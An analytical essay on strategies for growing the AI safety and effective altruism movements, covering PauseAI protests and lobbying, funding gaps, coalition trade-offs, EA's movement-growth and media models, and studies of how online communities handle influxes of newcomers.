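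The industry also has far more money. Leading the Future, a network of American political funds backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by April 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Governments and companies also fear that a rival will overtake them if they slow down, so Da Rui and Fournes want a treaty that binds everyone. They think campaigners in each country can make signing it popular. But in mid-2026 PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia, and public pressure on politicians in a country like Belgium gives the Chinese government little reason to sign.

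### Concern that isn't yet a priority

Rob Wiblin, who wrote 80,000 Hours' November 2026 call to action, thinks the US government could stop a race to superintelligence with little difficulty if that were its top priority, or perhaps its second or third. If China also saw the danger, a treaty would benefit both countries. If it didn't, the US could brief Chinese officials on the evidence, offer concessions, threaten to race or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects.

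That would require a large shift in public opinion. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Campaigners would have to move it from the bottom of that list to near the top of a much longer one. Wiblin replies that opinion on AI is flexible, is already shifting fast and will probably change sharply after further incidents.

Most of Wiblin's suggestions are ways for people who are already worried to show it. One is to tell friends candidly, because people learn which views are sensible from friends they trust. Another is to post about the worry repeatedly, because, Wiblin says, someone is paying for bot farms that make opposition to regulation look like the majority view. The most detailed advice is about contacting legislators. In surveys of American congressional staff, more than 90% said that a visit or a personalised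 email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member, and on most issues their offices hear from almost nobody.

Wiblin warns that form letters count for much less, and that having an AI submit a web form doesn't show that the sender cares. PauseAI has partly taken the opposite approach. Its software, Activoice, lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute, and its French campaign produced an estimated 1,000 or more emails. Da Rui and Fournes argue that representatives judge such mail by its volume and the commitment behind it, not by its prose. But an email that takes less effort shows less commitment, and the people who open the mail can tell.

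Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American organisation, made the case for public advocacy in 2023, when few people in AI safety wanted to address the public. *The case for AI safety advocacy to the public* distinguishes an inside game, played by people with access to companies and officials, from an outside game of public demands. She thought the community had neglected the outside game, and that playing it would help insiders propose a wider range of policies without seeming extreme. She also liked "pause" as a demand because people can understand it without learning how AI works. Advocacy is less neglected now that MIRI and 80,000 Hours both promote it, but her claim that the two games help each other doesn't depend on advocacy being neglected.

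### Organising before the crisis

Da Rui and Fournes borrow the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. After a shocking event, far more people than usual want to take part, and for a short time governments may do things that had seemed politically impossible. Only an existing movement can use that moment, because strangers can't find one another, agree on a demand and learn to lobby in two weeks.

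The events of 2026 partly tested this. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer for PauseAI before the summer, according to da Rui and Fournes. In the week of Coxon's resignation, 681 signed up, more than three months' worth at the earlier rate. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian news story from Srednja.hr, also attributes the figure of 681 to the Guardian. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that same week, according to the Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reposted. One of the organisers, Laiba Rehman, had put her astrophysics degree on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.

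Older groups benefited too. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity better known for defending green belt land, grew its supporter list from 400 to 4,000 as it opposed new data centres.

So existing organisations turned alarming news into supporters and protests within days, but they may not have been able to use everyone who came. Even before the July incident, da Rui and Fournes said newcomers were arriving faster than PauseAI as a whole could take them in.

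### From sympathy to action

Agreeing with a cause rarely makes people work for it. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause. Ties to other participants and experience of organising, rather than stronger convictions, mainly distinguished those who went from those who withdrew.

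PauseAI therefore tries to recruit through acquaintances and to train organisers who will train others. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a new group's first event with local people, travels to their city to help run it, and then brings the group into a monthly call with the other groups. About 60 volunteers attended a training conference in London in June 2025, and about 80 from fifteen countries attended one in Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks, attendees of the Brussels conference founded a Belgian branch and began exploring lawsuits over government negligence. New groups are fragile, though, and some ended when one or two people got busy or moved away.

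Others recruit through video. Akshyae Singh's Frame Fellowship is an eight-week programme for people who make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. One of its fellows, Michaël Trazzi, later organised Stop the AI Race's protest in March.

Trained volunteers then approach legislators. Joseph Miller, who runs the British branch, reports in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that more than 60 politicians signed its open letter criticising Google DeepMind for failing to keep its safety commitments. Several MPs who signed later spoke in a parliamentary debate that the group had proposed, and the group drafted some of the speeches. In Germany, volunteers briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. In *Fundraiser for PauseCon DC*, PauseAI US sought $500 to fly in two elementary-school music teachers from Boise, Idaho. Local leaders like them would learn to lobby, meet their members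 of Congress and then teach people at home to do the same.

These are mostly counts of activity, which can make results look better than they were. Miller also listed a documentary screening in Parliament that "helped to inform MPs and Peers". A sympathetic reader asked how many MPs had come, and remembered Miller saying only one or two.

Protests are meant to show politicians how many people care. Da Rui and Fournes follow Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who thought that political leaders take notice of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. So far the numbers are small:

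| Date in 2026 | City | Organiser | Estimated crowd | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | A few dozen to 200 | Transformer |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 400 | Financial Express |
| 21 November | London | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds" or roughly 1,000 | Yeni Şafak; ETV Bharat |
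| 5 December | London | Pull the Plug | Hundreds | Anews |

Formal membership is smaller still. Pull the Plug had about 300 members in October, mostly aged 20 to 40. PauseAI had groups in 17 countries by then, but its French branch, the first to support itself, had reported just over 100 paying members a few months earlier.

Miller wrote in the spring that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests was doubling roughly every seven months. The same reader objected that half the February marchers had come with Pull the Plug. Counting only people who came to ask for a pause, attendance at four protests over about two and a half years was 20, 20, 40 and 150, which isn't clearly exponential. The November march gives Miller some support. If attendance had doubled every seven months, February's 300 marchers would have become about 700 by November, and the 150 who came to ask for a pause would have become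 about 360. A turnout of 1,000 would exceed both figures, but if "hundreds" is more accurate, growth may already have slowed.

In one of the two outcomes Miller has in mind, a serious but survivable AI disaster brings a million people to Westminster. Growing from 1,000 to a million at the same pace would take almost six years. Rodriguez thinks 12 to 18 months may remain, which would be enough time for the crowd to reach only about 3,000 to 6,000. The plan therefore depends on the disaster multiplying turnout more than a hundredfold. Miller's reader put the chance of success at about 0.5% by multiplying guesses for three things that all have to happen: a 50% chance that the growth continues, a 10% chance of the right kind of disaster, and a 10% chance that the government responds.

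The other outcome looks more achievable. In it, PauseAI UK would have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with 20 in each constituency ready to write to their MP and turn up at meetings, though Britain's 650 constituencies would actually require 13,000. Miller's model is the American sugar lobby, whose supporters once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. A few people who care intensely can outweigh many more who care a little. But those callers were defending their own jobs, and most people don't yet feel that superintelligence threatens them personally.

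### Who belongs in the coalition

Transformer argued in April 2026 that the AI safety community should start with the feelings people already have. For years its members had preferred closed meetings and long blog posts, partly because they feared that public attention would start a race. Lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals filled the gap they left. The article calls for a much broader base, including people who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres.

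Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the people most affected will fight hardest. McCoy argued that Congress will pass some AI law anyway, and whichever groups turn up will shape it. AI safety advocates can't match the industry's money, but they could ally with people who have power as workers, customers and voters. John Sherman, a former television producer who mainly fears extinction, thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination".

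Such a coalition can be very wide. More than 40 organisations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI. However, endorsing a declaration takes little effort and doesn't commit an organisation's members to march or change their votes. Humans in Control, a cross-partisan group that began in January 2026, hopes to go further and make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election.

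Leicht told Transformer that a movement which takes up everyone's concerns may lose the one that matters most. If a coalition won a ban on new British data centres and strict rules on children's chatbots, local residents and parents would have what they wanted and could stop campaigning, while a company in Texas went on training a dangerous model. Wiblin similarly advises people who fear extinction to tell their representatives so directly, to avoid being "lumped in" with broader concerns. A coalition can also become partisan. One reader of the Transformer article pointed out that a purely left-wing movement wouldn't influence a right-wing administration.

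People who attended the February march in London disagreed about whether this was already happening. PauseAI's leaders were delighted. Da Rui and Fournes reported that people who had come because of AI's present harms converged on the demand for a pause "of their own accord" at the closing assembly. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* said that generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies had overshadowed the talk of extinction. One person at the march claimed that Anthropic had given in to the American government, though that same day the government declared the company a supply chain risk for refusing. Another was handing out leaflets against designer babies. Both accounts could be accurate, because people can agree to slow AI down for very different reasons. A march can work on that basis, but the differences will matter when somebody drafts a law.

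By the end of the year, supporters seemed to be choosing between the two groups according to what worried them. Yeni Şafak quoted three people at PauseAI UK's November march, and all three talked about extinction. Two weeks later, marchers with Pull the Plug told ETV Bharat about corporate power, lost jobs and damage to farmland. A handful of interviews is weak evidence, but these don't suggest that people who join over data centres soon come to worry about superintelligence.

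Campaigners have several ways to stop a coalition from drifting. PauseAI's main policy is in its name. Its branches may not contradict a short set of founding documents, and the global organisation can take the name away from any that do. Stop the AI Race lets anyone march but makes a single demand. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a group called Firebell, whose members would endorse one statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, and spread the word. Marchers also police one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* describes a spring 2026 march in San Francisco where others shushed someone who tried to start a chant of "You will not replace us!", which white nationalists had used in Charlottesville in 2017.

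Of these, a single demand seems the most promising because allies can support it for different reasons. It works only if meeting the demand would slow the most advanced AI, which a ban on local data centres might not do.

### How little money the groups have

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 across more than 15 countries between 2023 and mid-2026. Its British branch costs about £100,000 a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the July incident at OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant. That is more than 60 times what PauseAI spent over the whole period.

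Gates, who founded Humans in Control, wrote in November 2026 that grassroots advocacy was arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Groups that are always short of money may become too cautious to act when they have the chance, and new funding would be most useful within weeks. But most of the groups in Gates's roundup wrote their own entries for potential donors, and nobody had independently verified those entries.

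Some groups have money. Irreplaceable could afford to pay its organisers $2,000 a week, and Pull the Plug has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry.

Low spending shows that funders have neglected this work, but not that more money would make it succeed. Fournes was at least 80% confident that with ten times the resources, PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. Even if that is right, it might be too late, because two years from mid-2026 is mid-2028, after the point of no return that Rodriguez fears.

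### Would activism alienate AI researchers?

Activists who attack AI companies risk losing the goodwill of the people who would have to make AI safe. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made this objection in 2022 and called the argument for turning against the companies "pretty slim". The leading companies funded good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and most other AI researchers were neutral or positive about safety. If safety advocates tried to stop AI research, those researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Shaming would also work best on companies whose leaders cared about safety, so it could help rivals who didn't care take the lead.

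Four years later, Alexander was encouraging readers to join PauseAI or Stop the AI Race. He reported that employees of several AI companies were organising to hold their chief executives to their promise to pace frontier AI development. Their example, like that of Pull the Plug's anonymous backer, suggests that activism needn't turn insiders into enemies. But these insiders were probably already worried. The objection is mostly about researchers who weren't, and nobody in this argument has measured how they react.

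A movement can deal with part of the problem by choosing its demands carefully. Stop the AI Race asks each company to pause only if every other major lab does the same, so a cautious company wouldn't fall behind by agreeing. Tactics matter too. Pull the Plug's members burst into a dinner for technology executives in London, shouting slogans. Fournes calls this sort of direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets companies portray campaigners as criminals.

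Some critics worry about the opposite danger, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Williams (2026) takes this view in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, made a similar point in an earlier survey of AI safety experts. If people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, Filan said, you might suspect that something had gone wrong. Goodwill from AI companies can give safety researchers influence over what the companies build, but it isn't worth much if researchers keep it by never asking a company to stop.

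### What can recruits without technical skills do?

A movement doesn't need most of its members to do research. The rationalists who argued with Leong in 2019 doubted that many new recruits could contribute to AI safety research, and they may well have been right. But legislators want to know whether voters care, and a music teacher can show them that as well as a computer scientist can.

Some recruits add initiative as well as numbers. A maths teacher with no political connections, who became a founding director of PauseAI Australia, began contacting politicians in early 2025 and found that direct, individual communication worked, though "way too gradually". The teacher admitted that fifty people who were already close to politicians would have done much better, but those people weren't trying.

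Volunteers can also help technical work indirectly, but only if their movement wins a delay. A one-year delay would give every alignment researcher another year to work on the problem, which might be worth more than a few extra researchers.

The movement's larger harm to research may come from drawing technical people away from it. Miller was an AI safety researcher and suspended a doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI UK. Fournes left a ten-year career in deep learning. If excellent researchers are as scarce as advocates of the truth-seeking strategy believe, a movement that recruits many people like Miller and Fournes could slow the research it is trying to gain time for.

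## The case for selective growth

Most of the theory behind selective growth, the middle position between the two strategies, comes from effective altruists, who had to decide in the mid-2010s whether their small, fast-growing movement should seek publicity. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and supports its university groups, adopted two of their models. Because of these models, CEA was wary of the mass media for years, but it has since reversed much of that policy.

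### Awareness and inclination

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, describes each person by their awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and their inclination, which is how favourably they regard it or would regard it if they knew more. On a chart with awareness on the horizontal axis and inclination on the vertical, almost everyone starts on the left. The movement consists of the people in the top right, who know a lot about it and like it. Its informed opponents are in the bottom right.

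People move right as they learn more, and some drift up or down on the way. The model assumes that they don't forget what they learn, and that the movement grows mainly through its own members. Informed supporters tell others about it, and newcomers' opinions depend partly on how many supporters and opponents they meet. An active opposition therefore slows later recruitment. It can also weaken the movement politically, since a small group that nobody opposes may change policy more easily than a larger one with vocal opponents.

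Cotton-Barratt compares two ways to grow. Publicity, such as a stunt that newspapers report, raises awareness. Advocacy, such as a persuasive article, reaches fewer people but improves their inclination. Which works better depends on where the movement is heading:

| Long-run outcome | What happens | Cotton-Barratt's example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The movement is big enough to do all the useful work, so it stops growing | Raising money for a specific project |
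| Collapse | People turn against the movement or lose interest | Marxism |
| Controversy | Nearly everyone knows about it, some take part and many object | Abortion |
| Acceptance | Supporting it becomes normal | Ending the use of lead in consumer products |

Under saturation or acceptance, the movement has a natural eventual size, and extra recruits only help it get there sooner. Measured in years of one person's work on the problem itself, the benefit is:

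(eventual size − current size) × time gained

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Recruiting 10 extra people puts it a day ahead. That adds a day's work from each of the 90,000 people yet to join, or about 250 years of work in total, so each extra recruit is worth about 25 years. On these numbers, a member who can bring in one person with a year's effort should do that instead of working on the problem. If the movement will stop at 20,000, each recruit is worth only about two and a half years.

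Such calculations tend to overstate the value of recruitment. Signing up people who were about to join anyway hardly speeds up a movement's overall growth, and Cotton-Barratt would discount that kind of outreach by as much as a factor of ten. Recruits also matter less to a movement's future size if outside events drive its growth. This caveat is serious for AI campaigns, because the July incident at OpenAI and Coxon's resignation brought PauseAI many of its volunteers in 2026.

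### How a successful stunt can shrink a movement

A movement heading for controversy can change its eventual size, so it has more to lose. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with another imaginary movement, which has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will reach a million. A stunt would bring in 300 people at once, a month's growth, but permanently deter 1% of everyone who might have joined.

- In the short run, 1% of the membership is 100 people, so the movement is 200 ahead.
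- Running a month ahead of schedule all the way to a million is worth about 82,000 person-years of work.
- Once growth levels off, the movement has 10,000 fewer members than it would have had. Over twenty years, that costs 200,000 person-years.

The stunt destroys more than twice as much work as it creates, although it would look like a success to anyone who counted members the following week. The losses overtake the gains about eight years after growth levels off.

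Slight changes in attitude matter so much because active supporters are a tiny, unusually favourable part of the population. Suppose attitudes among a billion people follow a normal distribution, and only those at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average join. That gives about 72,000 supporters. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 would add about 35,000 more, an increase of almost half.

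Cotton-Barratt thought EA was probably heading for controversy, and advised its members to avoid hostility and moralising, follow social norms and win over good communicators early. Dropping unpopular ideas might also help the movement grow, but could remove whatever made it valuable. In areas such as reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), however, few people had seen credible work, so doing some might attract more support than outreach would. In that case, the model supports much the same approach as the truth-seeking strategy.

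The weakest part of the advice is the assumption that a movement can improve people's inclination. An early commenter on the forum version of Cotton-Barratt's paper doubted this and thought awareness mattered more. The Centre for Effective Altruism later moved some way towards this view. Its *Models of Community Building* says that inclination seems harder to change than awareness, so the Centre concentrates on reaching people who are already sympathetic rather than persuading those who aren't.

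In a foreword from November 2017, Cotton-Barratt added a drawback of growth that the original paper had left out. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, and extra work on the same problem brings diminishing returns, so a movement that doubles in size may produce much less than twice the value. People also differ in how much they can contribute, so the ideal community might include as many as possible of those who are very well placed to help and few others. For some problems, that would mean staying quite small.

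This correction applies better to a research field than to a campaign. Ten thousand people who each write to their own MP hardly need to coordinate, and an MP who gets twenty letters doesn't care which writer is smartest.

### How much survives the telling

A movement's ideas can also become distorted as it grows. Kerry Vaughan's fidelity model, which CEA introduced in 2017, ranks ways of spreading ideas by how much of their content and nuance survives. EA's audience usually hears the words correctly, but a short interview leaves out most of the reasoning, and people fill the gaps themselves.

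Fidelity has four components:

- **Breadth:** how many ideas the method has room for.
- **Depth:** how much detail and nuance each idea gets.
- **Environment:** whether people in that setting are willing to change their minds.
- **Feedback:** whether the speaker can find out what the listener has misunderstood.

A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation does well on each.

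The standard example is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The full argument covers whether someone else would do a charity job just as well, what each person is unusually good at and which skills will be useful later. One philosopher published a 15-page paper on it, and another advocate wrote a 100-page master's thesis. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Many people learned about EA from this coverage, and some concluded that EA meant earning as much as possible and giving the money to charity. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the coverage probably raised awareness without improving inclination.

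CEA therefore preferred to spread ideas in person, locally and through detailed research, and discouraged coverage in the mass media. The policy assumes that people who properly understand the ideas will like them. If some people understand the ideas well and still object, a more accurate explanation will leave them better informed but still opposed.

### The cost of staying quiet

In *Revisiting EA's media policy*, Arepo (2022) complained that nobody had tested the policy in the roughly five years it had been in place. A few people doing exactly what a movement wants may achieve less than many people doing something similar. The animal rights movement grew out of Peter Singer's arguments but changed them considerably, and people who merely eat less meat practise a diluted form of the veganism Singer recommended. Arepo thought both had done animals a lot of good.

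Arepo also argued that if supporters avoid journalists, critics will do most of the talking. At a board games event, the only thing Arepo's neighbour had heard about EA was an allegation of abuse. A hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool invited a journalist from The Economist, then turned the journalist away at the door. The article ended with a local hotelier complaining about the noise. A friend had advised the hotel against the visit, but she was relying mostly on her own experience, so the episode shows how wary people had become but isn't good evidence about CEA's policy.

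The policy was meant to protect EA's reputation, but it also concentrated attention on the few people the movement did encourage to speak. EA's reputation came to depend on them, and one, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud.

In a reply, Habryka called avoiding journalists a healthy norm, like not smoking. He said almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community in the previous ten years regretted it, because the journalist had twisted their words. He didn't want CEA to decide who could speak, and thought public written statements worked better. Others reported better experiences, including one who had gone on the radio for a London group in 2018. Both sides were arguing from anecdotes, and another commenter half-jokingly suggested flipping a coin for each interview request and comparing the articles.

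An idea needs more protection when getting it slightly wrong does more harm. People who half understand the case for effective charities may still buy more malaria nets, but Habryka feared that people who half understood the case about superintelligence might decide to build one first. CEA's caution therefore made more sense for AI than for global poverty. Arepo's proposal to try a more open policy first in languages with relatively few speakers would limit the damage in either case.

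### CEA returns to growth

CEA deliberately gave growth a low priority in 2024. In a strategy for 2025 and 2026, posted on the EA Forum, its leaders made growth their main aim. They admitted that effective altruists hadn't spoken up for themselves and had let critics define them. But they didn't want to grow regardless of the risks, which included bad actors, harm to the community's culture and reasoning, and newcomers having a bad experience.

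Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, report that the Centre aimed to grow by 7.5–10% in 2025 and did much better at every level of involvement:

| Level of involvement with CEA's programmes | 2024 | 2025 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | 47,000 | 58,000 | 25% |
| Actively involved | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| Committing to impact | 3,900 | 4,900 | 25% |
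| Making significant contributions | 2,250 | 2,700 | 20% |

The Centre says it achieved this without lowering its standards. Attendance at its selective EA Global conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943 with the same admissions bar, and average satisfaction also rose. The Centre held back programmes it didn't think were ready to expand. Total spending barely changed on a like-for-like basis.

These are respectable results, but some of the increase was recovery from two years of decline. Most people in the largest group had only viewed three or more pages of a website. To count as making a significant contribution, someone had to have used CEA's programmes recently and hold a job CEA considered high-impact. Li and colleagues don't claim that the programmes caused all those careers. Some percentages for smaller programmes are also wrong. A rise from 36 to 84 highly engaged students appears as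 233% but is actually 133%.

CEA drew many more people to online events without drawing more into written discussion. Attendance at the events more than doubled, but the number of people who logged in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%, and the number who both read widely and wrote something there fell slightly. Attendance figures don't show whether the newcomers absorbed the community's norms.

CEA found publicity much harder. *Building sustainable momentum*, by its chief executive, Zach, and chief of staff, Oscar, reports that CEA wanted to expand its communications team from one person to seven in 2025 but finished the year with three. Its social media followers grew by 15%. It limited its work with spokespeople because this took too much staff time, and it saw no sign yet that its efforts had improved EA's public image. For 2026, it planned to pitch stories to the media and produce material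 with a wider reach. It also set a lower growth target of 10–15% to prepare for faster growth from 2027.

Other people began telling EA's story before the movement did. In September 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior figures in the Trump administration had made EA a target. According to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families". Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, called the attention a chance to open up instead of retreating.

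Better publicity might not have prevented the attacks. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times, took them as a sign of how influential EA had become. It observed that effective altruists are few but include many gifted young people who went into AI. Some of them helped start OpenAI and Anthropic and probably sped up the technology they hoped to control, much as Habryka had complained.

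Masley (2026), in *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, proposes a compromise between saying nothing and relying on slogans. Masley, who helped build EA's network in Washington, wants many more people to explain the ideas at length, as they would to a smart friend, without having to defend everyone else who holds them. The conclusions can look insane to anyone who hasn't seen the reasoning, and vague statements about wanting to do good don't supply it. Essays like this would convey the ideas accurately and wouldn't depend on a few official spokespeople, but they would mostly reach people who enjoy long essays.

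CEA's older preference for conversation also survives. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *College EA Meetups Everywhere* listed 79 meetups at universities in 15 countries. Anyone could come without having read anything, so people selected themselves by turning up to talk.

### Growth or culture

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism (EA), thinks the movement has been paying too much attention to its size. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, October 2025), he urged effective altruists to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI (AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert), including neglected subjects such as the welfare of AI systems and the danger that someone uses AI to seize power. He still considered growth extremely valuable, but thought "cultivating" the community's culture would now do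 more good.

He illustrates the argument with a formula that economists use for a country's output:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

V is the good a movement does, K its money, L its labour, and A its culture, institutions and knowledge. In this simple version, increasing money and labour by 10% has the same effect as improving culture by 10%. MacAskill then allows for diminishing returns, since a movement does the easiest and most valuable work first. With an illustrative combined exponent of 0.5 on money and labour, 10% more of both would produce only about 5% more good, while a 10% better culture would still produce 10% more.

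MacAskill expected AI company shares to make hundreds of donors rich and AI to do more and more of the work, so the movement's money and labour would both grow anyway. Recruitment usually takes years to pay off, but people already in the movement can change what they work on fairly quickly. However, nobody can measure A. MacAskill concedes that metrics are poorly suited to cultivation, so an organisation could work on its culture for years without knowing whether it had improved.

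MacAskill also criticizes the "PR mentality" he thinks leading effective altruists adopted after FTX, of asking what was good for EA's brand before asking what was true. He says EA will be controversial whatever it does, so further controversy would do little harm. Cotton-Barratt's model suggests otherwise, because controversial movements are the kind whose eventual size depends on how people feel about them. MacAskill would be right if most people had already made up their minds about EA. When he wrote, CEA still thought few people knew much about EA and that opinions of it weren't settled, though the attacks of 2026 may have settled some of them.

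One commenter replied that MacAskill was judging a practical movement by its intellectual excitement. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and an 80,000 Hours video about AI had reached seven million views. MacAskill answered that movements tend to get stuck on old priorities, and that a movement with the wrong priorities loses much of its potential impact even if it works hard.

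### Recruit, save or act

A model that grew out of a 2020 research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute asks how a movement should divide its resources over time. Its members can work on the problem, recruit others or take ordinary jobs and donate. It can spend its money on the problem or on recruitment, or invest it for later. The model calls a movement patient if:

δ < r − γη

Here δ is the rate at which the movement discounts the future, including the risk that a catastrophe makes its savings useless, and r is the return on its investments. The last term, γη, reflects that extra spending does less good as the world gets richer.

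A young, patient movement may need some members to earn and donate. As its savings grow, more members should work on the problem or recruit. Under the model's main assumptions, membership eventually levels off, because a fixed share of members leave each year and new ones become harder to find. For example, a movement that loses 10% of its members a year and can never recruit more than 1,000 a year will settle at no more than 10,000. This limit depends on the assumption about recruitment. If spending more could always bring in a few more recruits, the movement could keep growing.

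Waiting also has risks. One reader of the model warned that a market crash could easily wipe out 90% of FTX's value. Much of the wealth that effective altruists had expected to spend disappeared when FTX collapsed.

A near deadline raises δ sharply. If a community thinks there is an even chance of reaching Rodriguez's point of no return within 18 months, the risk is about 37% a year. Few investments can be expected to earn that much, so the community should spend now. The model leaves out a movement's ability to reduce the danger, but including it would probably strengthen this conclusion, because early success would leave more time for everything else.

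A deadline also changes whether Cotton-Barratt's stunt is worthwhile. If the imaginary movement has only 18 months and keeps growing by 10 people a day, its 300 extra recruits add 450 person-years of work, while losing 1% of its other members removes about 190. This fits Cotton-Barratt's view that awareness should come first when early work is much more valuable than later work. But he would put inclination first when the work requires political consensus. AI policy meets both conditions, so a stunt makes sense only if it doesn't alienate the legislators whose votes the movement needs within the same 18 months.

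A short deadline hurts slow, careful recruitment most. MacAskill estimates that a typical member of a university group needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety. On that estimate, the students who came to the meetups in autumn 2026 will be ready in late 2029, long after the window Rodriguez describes has closed. A community that believes in the short deadline can still be selective, but it should look for people who are already useful, such as experienced engineers and former civil servants, who might need only a few weeks to get started.

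## Does growth weaken a community's norms?

People who fear that growth will ruin a community's norms may be worried about any of four processes. These can happen together, but each would leave different evidence.

| Process | How it would weaken the norms | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Newcomers arrive faster than experienced members can teach them | Recent arrivals reason worse than earlier ones did at the same stage, especially where intake is fastest |
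| Opportunism | Money and status attract people with other aims | Newcomers' motives change when funding rises, and change back when it falls |
| Political pressure | Members pay a price for findings that hurt the cause | Members bury or soften inconvenient results more often than convenient ones |
| Exit | People who dislike the changes leave | Those who left were more critical, or more accurate, than those who stayed |

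Only dilution depends directly on how many people join. A small group can also attract opportunists or punish awkward findings, so if norms weaken after a period of growth, the cause may be something else. The rationalists who criticised EA in 2019, and Habryka in 2022, mostly warned about opportunism and political pressure.

### When a crowd arrives

The best-known story of dilution comes from Usenet, a network of discussion groups popular at universities in the 1980s and early 1990s. Every September, a new class of students annoyed the regulars until the students learned the local customs or left. After America Online gave its customers access, newcomers arrived year-round, and regulars complained that an "Eternal September" had ruined the network. Driscoll (2023), in *Do we misremember Eternal September?*, treats this as internet folklore. The dates given for it range from September 1993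 to 1994.

Reddit, a site made up of many forums, provided a much better test. Its administrators used to subscribe every new user to a default set of forums, so a forum that joined the set gained huge numbers of subscribers very quickly. Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017), in *Better When It Was Smaller?*, studied ten forums that joined in 2013 and 2014, using more than 45 million comments. One of them, NotTheOnion, grew from about 240,000 subscribers to over 3 million in a year.

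Members' reactions suggest that dilution did not ruin these forums. The average comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes) fell by about 0.35 points during the six-month transition, but over the following year it was about 0.30 points higher than before the change. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer. The forums' subject matter also stayed as distinct from the rest of Reddit as it had been.

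This is good evidence that a forum can survive a sudden influx, but weaker evidence about quality, because the newcomers voted too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that old members may have been unhappy but outnumbered. They also measured what people talked about, and a forum about AI risk could stay on topic while its arguments got worse. All ten forums were already large, whereas most AI safety groups are small. According to the research review in *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), sudden spikes disrupt small communities more than large ones.

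Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, looked at how one of the ten forums coped. NoSleep publishes horror stories, and everyone who comments has to pretend that the stories are true. Even complimenting the author on a nice story breaks the rules. NoSleep had more than 240,000 subscribers when it became a default forum in May 2014, and twice as many less than a month later. The twelve people Kiene and colleagues interviewed mostly thought it had come through well, for three reasons:

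- About a dozen moderators enforced the rules strictly and used a private forum to keep their decisions consistent.
- Ordinary members knew what a good story looked like and voted down comments that broke the rules until they disappeared from view.
- Software flagged likely violations, displayed the rules in the comment box and limited each person to one story a day.

The strictness had drawbacks. After the influx, the moderators banned stories about demons and vampires, and one writer contributed less because the tighter rules frustrated him. Only one of the twelve interviewees described themselves as a former member, so the study could easily have missed the people who minded most. NoSleep was also less active than you would expect from its subscriber numbers. Lin and colleagues found that after an initial jump, the number of people commenting each month grew by only 8% over the next year.

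Moderation is probably better at keeping a community polite than at protecting its judgement. NoSleep's main rule is easy to enforce because anyone can see when a comment breaks it. A moderator on an AI forum can delete insults and ask for sources just as easily, but can't tell at a glance whether someone's estimate of extinction risk is any good.

### When the defences drive people away

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia, by contrast, peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, suspected that the site's defences against bad edits were driving good people away. To separate newcomers who were trying to help from vandals, they rated the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, with help from volunteers and without seeing the dates.

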